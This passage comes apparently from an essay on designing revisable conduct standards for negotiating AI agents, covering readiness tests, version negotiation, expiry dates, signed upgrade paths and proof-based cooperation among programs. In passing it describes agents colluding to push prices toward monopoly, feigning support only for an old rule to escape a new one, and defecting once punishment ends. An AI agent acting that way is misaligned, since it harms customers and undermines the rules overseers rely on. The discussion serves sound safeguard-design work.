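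A standards body could set a target in advance, such as wrongful retaliation in fewer than 1 in 10,000 dealings. If a trial of 30,000 independent dealings produced no wrongful retaliation, the body could be about 95% confident that the rate was below the target in dealings like those tested. The trial would have to include agents from several developers and groups of different sizes, since agents that cooperated in groups of 4 often failed to in groups of 64. Repeating it with each developer's next model would show whether the result depended on behavior that training might change.

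The wording of a rule needs its own test. Two developers could independently implement the rule from the text alone, then let their agents negotiate. Inspectors who saw only the record of the negotiation would separately judge whether anyone had broken the rule. If they often disagreed, the rule would have the defect Singh found in FIPA's definition of "inform". A standards body could run this test now, because it needs neither stronger agents nor a large market.

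Scope is harder to settle by a show of hands, because some of the people a conduct rule affects, such as the customers of colluding sellers, won't be at the meeting. The standards body could simulate a market, as researchers have done with pricing programs, compare results with and without the rule, and reject any version that moved prices toward the monopoly level.

Developers would probably seem less willing to implement a standard than they are. A developer that wants everyone to adopt a rule may still refuse to go first, for fear that other agents will exploit its own. Suppose ten developers would each adopt a rule if at least five of the others did. All ten might say no if the chairs asked only whether they will implement it. If the chairs also asked how many others would have to join first, they would find that all ten were willing to adopt it together.

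## Standards designed to be revised

Even a careful readiness test will pass some rules that turn out to be wrong. A standards body risks less by acting early if it can correct those rules easily. This was Collingridge's own answer to the dilemma.

### Collingridge's remedy and its critics

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to help. As Croy explains, he thought that people deciding about a young technology don't know all the possible outcomes, so they can't sensibly assign probabilities to them. He would therefore have rejected the two-period model, which requires a value for *p*. He thought decision-makers should instead prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply" and the damage is small and can be undone quickly at little expense. He also valued choices that are insensitive to error, where even the wrong option does little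 harm, as with the choice between the two principles in the contract game.

Collingridge studied nuclear power, high-rise building and the US space shuttle, among other cases. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs of inflexibility he found: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialized infrastructure. A message format has almost none of these, but a conduct rule has several if developers can meet it only by retraining their models and need expensive laboratories to certify the result.

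Croy's main objection is that ease of correction costs money, so someone has to decide how much to spend on it. That decision depends on how frequent and how serious mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could predict. When a problem is urgent, a less flexible choice may be the reasonable one. Croy recommends ensuring that some, but not necessarily all, of the options under development are easy to correct.

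Genus and Stirling are more concerned with power. Collingridge wanted the groups that a technology affects to share control over it, each with a veto, and to keep debating it after it became entrenched. But he didn't say how to decide who is affected, or how weaker groups could get real influence. Genus and Stirling also doubt that small steps suit problems such as climate change, which need fast, sweeping action. They accept that this tension remains, even though small steps can add up to a large change.

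This critique matters for agents because a rule can be hard to correct even when its text is easy to edit. If a rule helps sellers' agents collude, customers pay higher prices, but a committee of sellers would have to vote to fix it. A revisable standard therefore needs to specify who can demand a review, and that should include people who had no part in writing it.

### Tools that make correction cheaper

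Version negotiation lowers the switching cost, *S* in the two-period model, because it lets developers upgrade at different times. Two agents each state which versions of a protocol they support, and they use one they share. In the July 2026 version of MCP, every request names its protocol version, and a server that doesn't support that version replies with a list of the ones it does, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Versions up to November 2025 negotiated through an opening handshake, so software that works with both old and new versions has to handle both methods.

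Version negotiation has to work from the start. In *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, Thomson and Pauly (2021) review the internet's experience and conclude that unused extension mechanisms fail most often. Every internet packet begins with a version number, but selecting a version by that number didn't work in practice, so engineers had to give the newer IPv6 a separate label outside the packet to send it over Ethernet. In email, by contrast, new header fields appear so regularly that mail programs have to ignore the ones they don't recognize, so adding another rarely causes trouble.

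If real changes to a protocol are rare, programs can send meaningless values at random to expose software that rejects unfamiliar ones, a practice engineers call grease. *Considerations For Maintaining Protocols Using Grease and Variability* (Pauly, 2025) also suggests varying how programs use the ordinary parts of a protocol. A2A has a compatibility feature for older clients, but it is off by default, so a server that upgrades without switching it on locks those clients out, according to *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*.

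Thomson and Pauly generally assume that nobody obstructs a change on purpose. This is reasonable for message formats but a poor assumption for conduct rules, because an agent can claim to support only the old rule when the new one forbids something profitable. Security engineers call the equivalent trick a downgrade attack.

An expiry date removes this excuse, and it lowers *S* further because developers know not to build as if the rule were permanent. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers adopted a milder version in 2026, in *Spec feature lifecycle and deprecation*. A feature they plan to retire stays in the standard for at least twelve months, or at least ninety days if it poses an active security risk. After that they may remove it, but nothing lapses automatically. With a true expiry date, a rule would lapse unless those who want to keep it made the case for renewing it. METR reported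 in November 2026 that the length of the tasks agents can do was doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continues, task length will grow about tenfold during a twelve-month notice period, so a harmful conduct rule would probably need the ninety-day period instead.

A standards body is more likely to learn how a rule works before adopting it if it has a test population of agents. It could keep a few hundred agents from several developers, including older models still in service, and apply each draft rule to half of them. If it kept the other half running without the rule after adoption, it would still have a comparison group once nearly every agent in real use followed the rule.

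The regulatory sandboxes in the EU's AI Act, where developers test systems under a regulator's supervision before release, are a partial precedent. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) explain in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that regulators can suspend a test that reveals serious risks, while companies that follow the sandbox's rules avoid fines. A standards body would want similar protection for volunteers, because otherwise developers would have a reason to keep their worst-behaved agents out of the test. But testing a conduct rule requires agents from rival companies in the same test, whereas a sandbox helps a company test its own system.

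Agreeing on conditions in advance shortens delay because the parties argue about the criteria once, before they know whom a change will hurt. MCP's policy lists three grounds for retiring a feature: something else does the same job, it poses a risk that nobody can fix in place, or hardly anyone uses it. For a conduct rule, developers could agree to suspend its retaliation clause if agents wrongly retaliated in more than 1 in 10,000 dealings for two consecutive quarters. They could also agree that a rule binds nobody until six of ten developers have signed, so that none is bound alone.

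Such conditions need data that the parties trust. MCP has no shared usage figures, so for now the third ground depends on what the maintainers of its software kits say. Developers whose agents had retaliated would hold much of the evidence about wrongful retaliation.

Setting the layers of a standard at different times limits how far a mistake in one layer spreads. FIPA defined accepting a proposal in terms of informing, so the flaw in its definition of "inform" spread to messages about bargaining. If a message carries only a label for the conduct rule in force, not the rule itself, developers can replace the rule without changing the message format. Coiera conjectures that no standard in an open, changing system stays single and fixed. For example, the bayonet socket for light bulbs dates from about 1870, Edison patented a rival screw socket some 12 years later, and hundreds of socket types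 now exist.

Coiera adds that two standards need to match only in the parts that a shared task uses. Two agents with different rules on retaliation can still trade if a third party holds the payment until delivery, because they then have little occasion to retaliate. A standard could apply the same idea within a single layer by requiring every agent to support a small fallback protocol and letting developers add extensions.

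### Upgrading a rule that agents expect to last

Most of these tools come from protocols in which a mismatch only stops a message. A conduct rule, however, works because each agent expects the others to follow it, so a revision can damage cooperation even when the new rule is as good as the old one. Tennenholtz's program is an extreme case because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the two defect against each other.

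If agents meet at random and half of them have upgraded to a new version of this program, half of all meetings pair an old version with a new one and end in mutual defection. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the average falls from 3 to 2.

Having the new version cooperate with the old one doesn't fix this, because the old version still defects against anything that isn't an exact copy. The old version then gets 4 and the new version gets 0. The table gives average payoffs in both cases.

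| Share upgraded | New version defects against old: new / old | New version cooperates with old: new / old |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 / 2.8 | 0.3 / 3.1 |
| 25% | 1.5 / 2.5 | 0.75 / 3.25 |
| 50% | 2 / 2 | 1.5 / 3.5 |
| 90% | 2.8 / 1.2 | 2.7 / 3.9 |

If the two versions defect against each other, an agent gains from upgrading only once more than half the population has upgraded. If the new version is lenient, agents that keep the old version do better at every stage.

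The problem arises even when agents don't read each other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) notes that the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has many equilibria, and that strategies from different equilibria typically don't cooperate with each other.

Everyone could instead switch on the same day. The operators of the internet's domain name system tried this in 2019, when they stopped working around servers that mishandled an extension. Thomson and Pauly report that the change took an enormous effort to coordinate and left a small number of servers, and the names they served, out of reach of most users. With the copy-matching program, if 5% of agents failed to switch that day, 9.5% of meetings would fail.

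The first version therefore has to provide for upgrades. It can do this by cooperating with any program that carries the standards body's digital signature. This is better than using a list of approved programs, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) consider brittle in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and which can't name programs that haven't been written yet. Once the body signs a second version that cooperates with the first, agents can upgrade whenever they like and everyone keeps getting a payoff of 3.

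This gives a lot of power to whoever holds the signing key. They could sign a program that defects and take 4 from every agent that trusts the signature. The body could reduce the danger by splitting the key among several organizations.

The upgrade path can also fail from disuse, as the internet's version number did. To prevent this, the body could use a form of grease, signing a version that differs only in a comment before it needs a real change. If an agent defected against another agent using the new version, its developer would know that it handles upgrades wrongly and could fix this while little was at stake.

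### Programs that cooperate on a proof

A more flexible program bases its choice on how its opponent will behave rather than on a text match. Barasz and colleagues analyze one called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its logic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Two FairBots seem bound to wait for each other and then defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first. In fact the two cooperate. The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate:

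1. A proof that both cooperate would contain a proof that each one does.
2. Each FairBot would find the proof about the other and so would cooperate.
3. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and the system can establish this much from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues mostly work with programs that can search through proofs of any length. Critch proved a similar result for programs that search only through proofs up to a fixed length, as any real program must.

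These programs tolerate many changes that would break exact matching. A new version can have different comments, search for longer proofs, or use another programming language or even another system of logic. But the two programs must still be able to read each other's code, and their systems of logic need a common core strong enough for the argument above. Each program must cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, and its search limit must grow with the length of the other's code, because both defect if the limits are too low.

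A standard could fix these requirements in its first version and leave the rest open. Thomson and Pauly similarly advise protocol designers to write down which features will never change. A condition that developers add later may break cooperation, as PrudentBot's demand about unconditional defectors did when its threshold was too high.

Which design comes first also matters. Oesterheld notes that the exact-match program defects against each of the four more robust designs, and they defect against it. Moving a standard from exact matching to proofs would therefore cause the losses shown in the table, unless the first version already provided for the move.

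Proofs don't help when a revision changes what counts as cooperating. Two programs might each prove that the other will "cooperate", even if one defines this as an equal split and the other as the Nash solution. No one can yet prove such things about a large language model either, so this approach suits only short submitted programs. A model could read those programs instead of proving anything about them, but even the best model in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* made mistakes.

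### The limits of revision

Strong parties can use a revision process to their own advantage. By the first review of a rule for the contract game, developers will know which role their agents usually have, and those whose agents do better under contract B will oppose any move to S. In MCP, the lead maintainers can veto any decision to retire a feature. Large implementers complained that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt". Their complaint is reasonable, but shorter support would probably do the most harm to small developers who can't rewrite their software quickly.

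Giving every affected group a veto, as Collingridge wanted, would protect weaker groups but make corrections rare. If ten groups each had a 90% chance of accepting a change, independently of the others, all ten would accept it only 35% of the time. A standards body could instead let any affected group start a review, but change the rule only if a large majority agreed.

Experts, too, can dominate a process. Genus and Stirling describe how the findings of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. A standards body that relied on a single laboratory to define defection would run a similar risk.

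Repeated change also tires adopters. MCP added batching, which sends several requests together, in March 2025 and removed it in June, so developers who had adopted it promptly had wasted their effort. Frequent revision does even more harm when versions don't cooperate with each other. Suppose each new version of the copy-matching program spreads steadily through the population over four months. The average payoff during those months is about 2.33 instead of 3. With a revision every two years the long-run average is 2.89, but with one every six months it is 2.56. An upgrade path would avoid this loss, but developers would still have to test every version, and some developers would start skipping versions. Harmless test versions, like the one with the changed comment, would test the upgrade path without requiring anyone to learn a new rule.

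Some commitments lose their force if people can reopen them. With the same payoffs, an agent that defects gains 1 immediately, getting 4 instead of 3, but loses 2 in each later dealing in which its partner punishes it. If there is always a 40% chance of another dealing, the agent can expect 0.67 later dealings and a loss of 1.33, so it does better to cooperate. If there is also a 20% chance before each later dealing that a revision wipes the record of past defections, the expected loss falls to 0.94. That is less than the gain of 1, so the agent does better to defect. A fixed expiry date could be worse, because agents would know when punishment will end. In Affonso's tests, some models stopped cooperating in the last round, apparently for the same reason.

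A standard can preserve the threat of punishment by carrying records over from one version to the next. It can protect existing agreements by applying each revision only to new ones. But a bad rule would then still govern every agreement already made under it, which raises *S* again.

Commitment races are less dangerous if agents can back down from threats. A standard could let agents drop threats at any time but hold them to promises to deliver or pay. Developers would first have to agree on how to tell threats from promises, since an agent that promises its owner to walk away from any offer below $6 is also threatening the agent it is negotiating with.
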